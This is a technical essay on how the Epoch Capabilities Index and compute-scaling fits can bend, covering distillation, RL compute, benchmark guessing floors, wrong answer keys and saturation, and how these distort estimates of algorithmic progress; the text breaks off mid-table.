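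Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" Transformer, undoing four later refinements: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Changing the optimiser (the rule for updating the model's parameters) also made little difference to the exponent, so these refinements shift the line but barely change its slope.

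The second result matters more than the first for the ECI. Nearly all the models on the index are Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs happened before the range the index covers. Within that range, the experiment suggests that changes in architecture leave k roughly unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data or post-training.

Gundlach and colleagues did find one scale-dependent change within the Transformer era, which bends the line rather than shifting or tilting it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Assuming Chinchilla's loss formula is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the older advice wastes a negligible amount of compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of about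 3.4 at 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The line for a model family that follows the older advice therefore bends away from the line for one that follows the newer advice, even though the architecture is identical.

This is a calculation, and nobody knows which rule many developers actually followed.

### Extrapolating to the scale of real training runs

Real training runs are far larger than these experiments, so Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers alone improves efficiency by a factor of 352, and that all the innovations they considered together improve it by a factor of about 3,360. Epoch AI reports a total of over 20,000 if the lines are extended to 10²³ FLOP.

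The obvious objection is that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, the experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Even the 26-fold gap seems to depend on a fitted line, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, and no LSTM in the experiment received that much.

Small errors in the exponents also become large errors in the total gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the fitted coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. An error of 25% is plausible because the gap is only 0.026, and published exponents for Transformers alone range from about 0.09 to 0.154, although those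 studies used different data and tokenizers.

The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but acknowledge that a full search over other settings at every size could narrow the gap. The direction of the result still looks fairly solid. The power laws fit closely, with an R² of at least 0.98, and the exponents barely change when the assumed floor varies within a reasonable range. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper line for Transformers than for LSTMs. The tilt probably exists, but the estimate of its size at 10²² FLOP deserves little weight.

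A tilt also changes what a measured rate of algorithmic progress means. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, changed nothing else, and kept buying more compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold over that range of compute, the usual method would measure a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

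The choice of reference matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of "mixture of experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network on each token. Each model is trained with more compute than the last. The series improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of two, a yearly improvement of zero. Effective compute has the same problem. If methods differ in k, a model's effective compute can grow quickly relative to one family and no faster than its actual compute relative to another.

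### Compute that the axis leaves out

So far, the horizontal axis has been taken as correct. In practice, the recorded compute of a model often excludes some of the compute that contributed to its score. Suppose that a family's score is exactly linear in the log of the compute that really went into each model, and that this is m times the recorded compute R. Then

C = k ln R + k ln m + b

If m is the same for every model, the recorded line shifts but keeps its slope. If m grows as a power of R, the slope changes. Any other pattern in m makes a straight line look curved.

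Distillation and reasoning training bend the line of scores against log compute in opposite directions. In the invented family below, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. In the third column, the developer distils the two smaller models from the largest, so they score as if they had used three times their recorded compute. In the fourth, the developer gives only the largest model extra reasoning training, which triples its compute but goes unrecorded.

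| Recorded compute (FLOP) | All compute recorded | Smaller models distilled | Extra training of the largest unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 120 | 124.8 | 120 |
| 10²⁵ | 130 | 134.8 | 130 |
| 10²⁶ | 140 | 140 | 144.8 |

With distillation, the score gains per tenfold increase in recorded compute are 10 and then 5.2, so the family looks concave. With unrecorded training at the top, the gains are 10 and then 14.8, so the family looks convex. The relation between score and actual compute is the same in every column.

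Such errors can be large. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. On a plot with a log compute axis, DistilBERT sits about one and a half orders of magnitude to the left of its teacher at nearly the same height. If the teacher's training is included, DistilBERT took 103% of the teacher's compute. Epoch AI also points out that distillation helps a developer reach an existing level of capability with little compute, but not a higher one.

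Leaving out distilled models does not fully solve the problem, because public information often does not reveal which models are distilled. Ho and colleagues suspect, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. Synthetic data is even harder to account for, because many recent models probably learned from some of it and developers rarely disclose how much. When the researchers added the known distilled models back in, their central estimate of algorithmic progress fell only from about sixfold to about fivefold a year. This is mildly reassuring, but the test does not measure the effect of undisclosed distillation.

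Even a comparison of two models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, is hard to interpret. With the average k of 0.168, GPT-5's roughly fivefold smaller training compute should put it 0.27 capability units below Grok 4, but at its high reasoning setting it scores 0.14 units above. Its b is therefore about 0.41 higher. At the rate of about 0.3 a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the frontier, this difference equals well over a year of progress, although the models were released a month apart.

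OpenAI may have had better methods than xAI. GPT-5 may also have benefited from larger models whose training compute is not counted in its total, or Grok 4's total may include a lot of compute that improved the model little. Epoch AI doubts that the gap reflects software progress, but public data are not enough to show which explanation is right. A curve fitted through the largest models will bend down at Grok 4 in any case.

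Unrecorded compute cannot explain everything that reasoning training adds, however. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Adding 3.75% moves a model 0.016 orders of magnitude along the log axis. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, in an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that early reasoning training improved models about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute, which is one order of magnitude. If R1-Zero's share was typical of early reasoning models, nearly all of that gain was a real rise in b. One drawback is that these models use more compute to answer each question, which training compute does not include either.

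### How scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards it for correct answers. Its share of compute has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar one from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Whether scores rise linearly with the log of total compute therefore increasingly depends in part on whether they rise linearly with the log of RL compute.

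Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the average share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems kept out of training. They found that it followed an S-curve in log compute:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (F_mid/F)^B)

Here F is RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, F_mid is the compute at which half the total gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. A training method can shift the curve by changing F_mid, make it steeper or flatter by changing B, or raise or lower its ceiling by changing A.

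In the experiments, a more precise number format in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Generating answers continuously, which keeps chips busy, raised B but changed the ceiling little. That gain comes from less idle time, so it appears when compute is measured in GPU-hours but would largely vanish if it were measured in FLOP. Some curves crossed when the researchers extended them, as methods that led at small budgets fell behind.

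With a ceiling of 1 and a starting rate of 0, the formula is exactly logistic in ln F, so the capability estimate rises in a straight line. With a ceiling below 1, the line flattens as compute grows. Take the reported ceiling of 0.61 and, for illustration, a starting rate of 0.2 and a B of 1. The pass rate is 40.5% at F_mid, and two tenfold increases in compute bring it to 57% and then 61%. The logit rises by 0.68 and then by only 0.14. On this test, no amount of RL compute will raise the method's pass rate above 61%.

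Other researchers report a straight line instead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names several, including Meta, which reports that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose in proportion to the log of the number of RL steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both shapes to two runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and some programming. The two shapes were nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range, with an average R² above 0.99.

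The runs then continued to nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the line overestimated its average score by a growing margin. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why both shapes fit. They prove that, in a simplified model of RL where training only changes how often the model picks a valid strategy, the S-curve and the straight line are both good approximations over a limited range. The error grows with the square of the change in the probability of picking a valid strategy over that range. A straight line should therefore fit well over such a range even if the curve eventually flattens.

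Doubling compute covers only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, too little to decide between the two. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first half of their longest run, and the rest of the run matched it, but this also tested only a doubling. Both groups plotted raw pass rates, not logits.

Even if scores rose exactly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, plotting them against the logarithm of total compute would not give a straight line. In the invented example below, pre-training compute is fixed, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points to the score.

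| RL compute, relative to pre-training | Score | Total compute, relative to pre-training | Points per tenfold increase in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 135 | 1.1 | 135 |
| 100% | 140 | 2 | 19 |
| 1,000% | 145 | 11 | 6.8 |

RL looks very efficient at first because it adds almost nothing to total compute. As RL comes to dominate the total, the slope falls towards 5 points. The combined curve is therefore sharply concave, even if neither stage of training has diminishing returns on its own axis. R1-Zero, at 3.75%, is near the top of this table, but a developer who increases RL compute tenfold with each generation moves down it quickly.

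The two stages also interact. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law for how the amount of pre-training changes the later RL learning curve. It also cites earlier work in which the gains from post-training could level off as both kinds of compute grew. If the gains from RL depend on the amount of pre-training, two models with the same total compute can have different scores and slopes, depending on how their developers divided it.

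## How the lowest and highest scores bend the line

Gaps in recorded compute distort the horizontal axis. Most faults in the vertical axis occur at the two ends of the range, where benchmark scores depend less on a model's ability and more on lucky guesses, wrong answer keys and the settings of the statistical fit.

### Guessing and wrong answer keys

Random guessing gets about 25% of four-option multiple-choice questions right, and the logit of 25% is −1.10. Under the plain scoring formula, a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 therefore cannot place a model more than about 5 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 0.08, the limit is about 14 points.

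Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the highest score a model can get. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores about 95%, which has a logit of 2.94. That score corresponds to at most 14 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.21, or 37 points if the slope is 0.08.

In the table, the logit of a model family's score on a benchmark without guessing or wrong answer keys rises in steps of 2. With guessing, the observed score is 25% plus three quarters of the true score. With wrong answer keys, it is 95% of the true score.

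| True logit | Observed gain with 25% guessing | Observed gain with 5% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 0.36 | 1.99 |
| −2 to 0 | 1.18 | 1.96 |
| 0 to 2 | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.97 | 1.00 |

Guessing flattens the low end of the curve, so a model family that improves linearly seems to speed up as it leaves the floor, which makes the curve convex there. Wrong answer keys flatten the top and make the curve concave there. This flattening starts well before the limit. For example, at a true score of 88%, wrong keys already lower the measured score by 0.37 logits.

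Ho and colleagues mention both limits in a footnote, but the curve they fitted runs from 0% to 100%. According to its *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI now rescales the scores before the fit so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest attainable score counts as one.

These corrections are sensitive to small errors in the estimated maximum score. Suppose a model scores 93% on a benchmark with an estimated maximum of 95%. Its corrected odds of success are 0.93/0.02. If the true maximum is 94%, the odds are 0.93/0.01, twice as high. This one-point error therefore moves the model by 0.69 logits, which is 3.3 ECI points at a slope of 0.21 and 8.7 at a slope of 0.08.

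For the lowest scores, the correction removes the average effect of guessing but not the random variation. On a 100-question test, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, which the rescaling increases to 5.8. A guesser with 30 right answers gets a corrected score of 6.7%, and one with 24 gets a negative score. Formatting errors can also push a model below the guessing rate. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, even if the model picked the right option.

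Wrong keys also make the concave curve from a power law in the error rate bend more. In the earlier example, a family starts with half the questions wrong and its error rate falls as F^(−0.3), where F is compute in multiples of the starting amount. If wrong keys cause 5 percentage points of those errors, more compute cannot remove them, and the error rate is

E = 0.05 + 0.45 F^(−0.3)

| Increase in compute | Logit gain, no wrong keys | Logit gain, 5% wrong keys |
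|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

When 5% of the answer keys are wrong, accuracy cannot exceed 0.95 and its logit cannot exceed 2.94, so the gains in the logit fall towards zero. Dividing the accuracy by 0.95 before taking the logit removes this extra bend, because the remaining error rate is 0.47 F^(−0.3), which is again a pure power law. The analyst can make this correction only if they know the share of wrong keys.

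### Benchmarks that almost no model can do

Most models score close to zero on a new and very hard benchmark, so the estimate of its difficulty depends on a few correct answers. Suppose that on a benchmark with 50 questions, a model with an ECI of 150 solves one and a model with an ECI of 155 solves two. The logits are −3.89 and −3.18, which gives a benchmark slope of 0.14 and a difficulty of 177. If the second model had solved three questions, the slope would be 0.23 and the difficulty 167. If it had solved only one, the slope would be zero and no finite difficulty would fit.

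If a later model solves half the questions, its ECI based on this benchmark alone would be 177 or 167, depending on one answer from an older model.

Ho and colleagues think errors of this kind are mostly overestimates. Few models did well on their newest benchmarks, so most of the data lay on the flat part of the curve, and they expect the fit somewhat overestimated those benchmarks' difficulty. The first models to do well on a hard benchmark would then score too high, which would bend the top of the plot upwards. As more models reach the middle of the benchmark's range, the fit can lower its difficulty estimate, which lowers the earlier models' scores.

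Many of a frontier model's other benchmark scores are near the maximum and do little more than set a lower limit on its capability, so its position depends on a few hard tests. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how fast precision declines near the maximum by dividing the typical scatter of scores around the fitted curve by the steepness of the curve. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, a score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176, give or take 4.

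These figures imply a benchmark slope of about 0.20, since the logit of 95% is 2.94 and the two positions are 14.4 points apart. The error grows because the curve's steepness is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score, and this product is 5.3 times smaller at 95% than at 50%.

According to the post, its assumption of constant scatter is poor near 0% and 100%, where scores vary less. The current ECI fit, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, instead makes the scatter proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The error in a model's estimated capability then grows by a factor of only 2.3 between scores of 50% and 95%, and a score of 95% would locate the model to within about 1.7 points.

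### How the fit treats extreme scores

The 2025 fit included a ridge penalty, a term added to the squared errors that grows with the square of every capability, difficulty and benchmark slope. If several solutions match the scores about equally well, the penalty favors the one with values closest to zero. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 divided by the number of free parameters. If Ho and colleagues scaled theirs the same way, the weight for their 253 parameters was about 0.0004.

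A penalty that small hardly affects a model with middling scores. For example, if a model has GPT-5's raw capability of 2.65 and scores 50% on each of four benchmarks with a slope of 0.08 per ECI point, the penalty lowers its estimate by about 0.03 ECI points. If all four scores are 99%, the penalty lowers the estimate by about 7 points, because a large change in capability near the ceiling barely changes the predicted scores. With a slope of 0.21, the reduction at 99% is about 1.5 points.

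The penalty therefore bends the top of the curve down. It also lowers the estimated difficulty of hard benchmarks that few models have solved, which offsets some of the overestimate. Epoch AI still uses the penalty for domain-specific indexes such as the Math ECI, which need only two benchmarks per model and so can depend heavily on saturated tests.

The general index now uses flat priors, so the fit starts by treating every raw capability between −50 and 50 as equally likely. As a result, models with extreme scores get wide intervals instead of being pulled towards the middle.

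Epoch AI also clips scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, because the beta distribution it uses for the scatter cannot produce exactly 0 or 1. A perfect score counts for less than the logit of 0.999, which is 6.9. On a benchmark whose scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, the expected score that best fits an observed 0.999 is 98.8%, with a logit of 4.4. If the limit were 0.9999, the best fit would be 99.3%, with a logit of 4.9. The difference is about 2 ECI points at a slope of 0.21 and 6 at a slope of 0.08, so the arbitrary choice of limit somewhat affects the ECI of models with many perfect scores.

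The inclusion rule has a larger effect. Ho and colleagues kept any model with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. That band spans about 21 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and 55 points on one with a slope of 0.08. The rule excludes models whose position would be mostly guesswork. But a weak model near the threshold is more likely to be included if its scores were lucky, which should raise the bottom of the plot slightly. A very strong model has no ECI until there are enough benchmarks on which it scores below 0.9.

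The 90% intervals in Epoch AI's September 2026 data show how precision varies along the scale.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-tuned-alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 | 6.1 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 | 3.3 |
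| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

Part of this pattern comes from the scale's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An error in the estimated distance between them shifts scores outside that range, and the shift grows in proportion to how far out the scores are. If the true distance were 5% smaller than estimated, Claude Fable 5's score would rise and LLaMA-7B's would fall by nearly 2 points each.

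The compute slope comes from the Llama families, which lie in the less precise part of the scale. In the September data, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gain about 12, 15 and 8 points per tenfold increase in compute between their smallest and largest models. Based on the two anchor models, one unit of C is about 24 ECI points, so the values of k that Ho and colleagues estimated imply smaller gains of about 10, 11 and 7 points. Removing the guessing floor should widen the gaps between low scores, but Epoch AI has also changed its list of benchmarks, which may have contributed to the difference.

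The gains also shrink within two of the families. For LLaMA, the three steps between sizes add about 14, 13 and 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. For Llama 3.1, the two steps add about 11 and 5, if all its models were trained on the same amount of text. But LLaMA-7B's interval alone is wider than its family's whole gain of 14 points. The intervals probably exaggerate the uncertainty about differences within a family, since the models share many benchmarks and therefore many of the same errors. Wrong answer keys could explain some of the bend in Llama 3.1, because its largest model ranks above GPT-4, and GPT-4 had already left little room for improvement on older tests such as GSM8K.

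Including older models also changes the trend over time. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 results from before 2023, the estimated pace of the frontier fell from 0.55 to 0.42 capability units a year. Progress may have been slower then, but few models from those years have enough results for a reliable score.

### Averages with a fixed maximum

If an averaged index stood at 65 and kept gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would reach its maximum of 100 after a 3,200-fold increase, so the real curve has to flatten before then.

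An average score can still rise almost linearly in the middle of its range. With ten benchmarks that each have a slope of 1 and difficulties spaced one logit apart, a model at the midpoint of the difficulties averages 50%. Successive two-logit gains in capability then add 19.5, 17.4, 10.0 and 2.6 points. A model family's average could therefore look linear for a long time and then flatten within a few generations, even if the models' capability kept rising steadily.

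Index makers avoid the flat part by replacing tests. In June 2026, the Intelligence Index included Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of programming agents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 1 September, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 91.4% on Terminal-Bench v2.1, which leaves future models less than nine points to gain. At its "xhigh" reasoning setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 on the index, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Six days later, the company moved to version 4.3 of the index. In *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), Fable 5.1 scores 53, about 12 points lower than before, and shares the lead with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

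Making an index's benchmarks harder changes the shape of its curve, so adding 12 points back to every score would not join the two versions. If all ten benchmarks in the invented index become two logits harder, a model at 87% drops to 70%, a model at 50% to 30%, and a model at 13% to 3%. The curve becomes steeper at the top, where the strongest model's next two logits add 17 points instead of 10. It becomes flatter at the bottom, where scores that were well spread out are now bunched near zero. A compute slope from one version therefore does not apply to the next.

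### Compression at the top of the ECI

The ECI has no maximum, but its scale can still shrink at the top, as some school test scales have. In *Increasing Item Complexity* (1985), Wendy Yen studied tests that covered a wide range of difficulty. As the tests got harder, the estimated slopes of the questions often rose, and the spread of estimated abilities shrank. Yen suggested that harder questions draw on more skills at once, so a statistical model that assumes a single ability misrepresents them. A formula she derived from this idea predicted the shrinkage in several sets of simulated data.

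AI benchmarks may have the same property, since many of the newer ones test long tasks that combine planning, programming and the use of tools. If the fit gives such benchmarks steeper slopes, each logit gained on them adds fewer ECI points, and the curve bends down at the top. FrontierMath's hardest tier has a fairly steep slope of about 0.20, but ARC-AGI is just as steep at a lower difficulty. A test of Yen's explanation would need to compare slopes with difficulties across all the benchmarks in the index.

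At the top, the ECI itself is close to saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 score within 1.5 points of one another, and each score has an interval about 6 points wide. FrontierMath's hardest tier still separated some of the leading models in June, when The Decoder reported 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5. But a gain of two logits would raise a score of 88% only to 98%.

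More benchmarks do not necessarily solve the problem. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on a system card from Anthropic, describes the company's own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were below the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score more uncertain. Anthropic checks this index for acceleration by dividing the trend's recent slope by its earlier slope. Compression at the top would lower that ratio even if progress had not slowed.

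So saturation has made the ECI less precise at the top. Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, almost three times as wide as GPT-5.1's, partly because GPT-5.1 lies close to an anchor. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 6.4 points is about five and a half months of progress. The data show that Fable 5 is well above GPT-5, since even the lower end of its interval is 9 points higher, but they are too imprecise to rank it reliably against its closest rivals.

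Epoch AI keeps adding tests, including recent ones such as OSWorld 2.0, which measures computer use, and the Remote Labor Index. The intervals also depend on the scoring formula being right. Undetected wrong answer keys or steeper slopes on complex tasks would lower the scores of all the leading models together without widening the intervals.

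## What a wrong curve does to compute equivalents

A bend that looks small on a plot of scores can cause a large error in a compute equivalent, because the conversion exponentiates the score gap.

### The error formula

Let u stand for ln F, and let C(u) be the true curve of the reference family. The family reaches a starting score C₀ at u₀ and would reach the new model's score C* at u*. The straight-line conversion puts the new model at

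û = u₀ + (C* − C₀)/k

The score gap C* − C₀ is the integral of the local compute slope, C′(u), from u₀ to u*. Substituting that integral and subtracting u* gives the error in log compute:

û − u* = ∫ (C′(u)/k − 1) du, taken from u₀ to u*

Exponentiating the error gives the ratio of the reported equivalent to the true one:

reported/true = exp(∫ (C′(u)/k − 1) du)

The integrand is zero where the local slope equals k. Where the slope is less than k, the integrand is negative and the conversion understates the compute equivalent. If k comes from the family's smaller models, the conversion therefore understates the equivalent for a concave curve and overstates it for a convex one.

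The sign of the error can flip if k comes from elsewhere on the curve. The invented family used earlier scores 1.0, 2.0 and 2.6 at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and a parabola through these points reaches 2.4 at about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With k from the two smaller models, the conversion gives 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is too low. With k from the smallest and largest models, it gives 5.6 × 10²⁵, which is too high, because a concave curve lies above the straight line joining its ends. Above the largest reference model, extending a line from that model with any k measured inside a concave family always understates the equivalent.

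The same relation can be written as

u* − u₀ = ∫ dC/C′, taken from C₀ to C*

Each small rise in score costs 1/C′ in log compute, so the flattest stretch of the curve accounts for most of the cost.

### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5

On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. The table converts this 0.84-unit gap to compute equivalents for several values of k.

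| Compute slope k | Where it comes from | 0.84/k | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Llama 2 | 4.2 | 67 |
| 0.18 | LLaMA | 4.7 | 106 |
| 0.168 | average of the three Llama families | 5.0 | 148 |
| 0.12 | Llama 3.1 | 7.0 | 1,100 |
| 0.084 | half the average (hypothetical) | 10.0 | 22,000 |

These multiples are arithmetic on published scores and slopes. Nobody has trained a Llama-style model up to GPT-5's level to check them.

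Halving k squares the multiple, so 148 becomes 22,000. If the true k is 10% below 0.168, the multiple is about 260, and if it is 10% above, the multiple is 94. The effect of an error in k grows with the gap between the models' scores. For two models only 0.1 units apart, the same 10% error raises the multiple from 1.8 to 1.9 at most.

A slope of half the average is plausible. The average k corresponds to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, and the step from Llama 3.1-70B to Llama 3.1-405B added about 5. That step is weak evidence because the two models' scores have intervals 6 or 7 points wide, but it is the measured step closest to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

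A real curve would more likely bend gradually than halve its slope at once. The next table assumes the slope is 0.168 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level and then changes by a fixed percentage with each tenfold increase in compute. The straight line gives 148 in every row.

| Change in slope per tenfold increase in compute | True multiple | Error of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| rises by 20% | 68 | 2.2 times too high |
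| rises by 10% | 94 | 1.6 times too high |
| none | 148 | none |
| falls by 10% | 290 | 2 times too low |
| falls by 20% | 930 | 6 times too low |
| falls by 30% | 15,000 | 100 times too low |
| falls by 40% | no finite answer | the family never reaches GPT-5's score |

Assuming a straight line causes a larger error when the true curve flattens than when it steepens. If the slope rises by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute, the straight line overestimates the compute equivalent by a factor of about two. If the slope falls by 20%, the straight line underestimates it by a factor of six. Once the slope falls by 37% or more, the family's remaining gains total less than the 0.84 units needed to close the gap, so no amount of compute is enough, although the straight line still gives a compute multiple of 148.

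### Yearly efficiency gains

The same sensitivity affects estimates of how fast algorithms and data improve. Ho and colleagues estimate the yearly gain, exp(Δb/k), separately for models that had the highest capability estimate at release and for models that had the highest b, meaning the best methods regardless of size.

| Family that supplies k | k | Δb per year | Yearly gain, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly gain, most efficient models (95% interval) |
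|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |
| Average k | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 9× |

A low k raises the estimate twice over. It is the divisor in Δb/k, and it also makes Δb larger, because an analyst who credits compute with less of the progress must credit methods with more. If the leading score rises by c in a year while the leading models' compute grows by a factor g, then Δb = c − k ln g, and

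yearly gain = exp(c/k)/g

The three pairs of k and Δb in the table fit this relation closely, with c at about 0.61 units and g at about 5.6. Both values are plausible, since Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly fivefold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs. At these values, a k of 0.20 gives a yearly gain of 3.7 and a k of 0.12 gives 29. Ho and colleagues report 20 for Llama 3.1, although their rounded k and Δb give 28. A k of 0.084 would give about 250.

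The yearly figure has the same weakness as the conversion from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, because it converts a whole year's gain in score into compute and then divides by a compute growth rate that is fairly well known.

These differences compound over several years. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's methods a million times as efficient, which seems hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Over six years, a fourfold yearly gain compounds to about 4,000-fold and a twentyfold gain to 64-million-fold.

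Other researchers build on the central figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues for gains of "about 6× per year" and combines hardware, investment and algorithms into a conservative estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. It estimates that compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Multiplying that by the gains from the three Llama families gives 16-fold to 80-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and argues that a legal threshold on training compute has to come down as methods improve. Over two years, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 9 at 3× a year, or 3,600 at 60× a year.

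Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own development without any growth in compute or staff. This happens in 49% of his simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. The acceleration never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli takes the rate from published estimates, which he says differ by an order of magnitude.

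### Averaging the slopes first

Ho and colleagues average k over the three families and then exponentiate, which gives a compute multiple of 148 for the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Converting with each family's k separately gives 67, 106 and 1,100, with a geometric mean of about 200 and an arithmetic mean of about 420. The figure of 148 is lower than either mean because the multiple depends on 1/k, and the average of several values of 1/k is larger than 1 divided by the average k. More importantly, a single figure leaves out the sixteenfold spread between the families.

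The slope estimates for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 probably differ by more than noise, in which case the average slope describes no family. Averaging first would be reasonable if all three families had the same true slope and the estimates differed only because of noise.

If an analyst has to choose one family, Llama 3.1 is the best match in range. Its largest model scores 129 on the ECI, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while LLaMA stops at 110 and Llama 2 at 114. If the true curve is concave, Llama 3.1's low k is also the best guide to the slope further up. But if undisclosed distillation lowered that k, the multiple of 1,100 is much too high. Public information doesn't settle why k is low, so it is better to report both results.

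Averaging slopes can also mislead within one family. Suppose the slope is 0.168 over the lower half of the gap and 0.084 over the upper half. The true compute multiple is about 1,800, but the average slope, 0.126, gives about 790, because the upper half takes twice as much log compute as the lower half.

### Beyond the largest reference model

Even with the Qwen family included, no reference model scores above about 129, so every conversion of a frontier score is an extrapolation. The extrapolations are also getting longer. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 45 points above Llama 3.1-405B, while the measured scores of the Llama 3.1 family span 14 points.

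The table extends a straight line upwards from Llama 3.1-405B, using each family's gain per tenfold increase in compute from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | GPT-5 (150) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points (Llama 2) | 25× | 170× | 1,000× |
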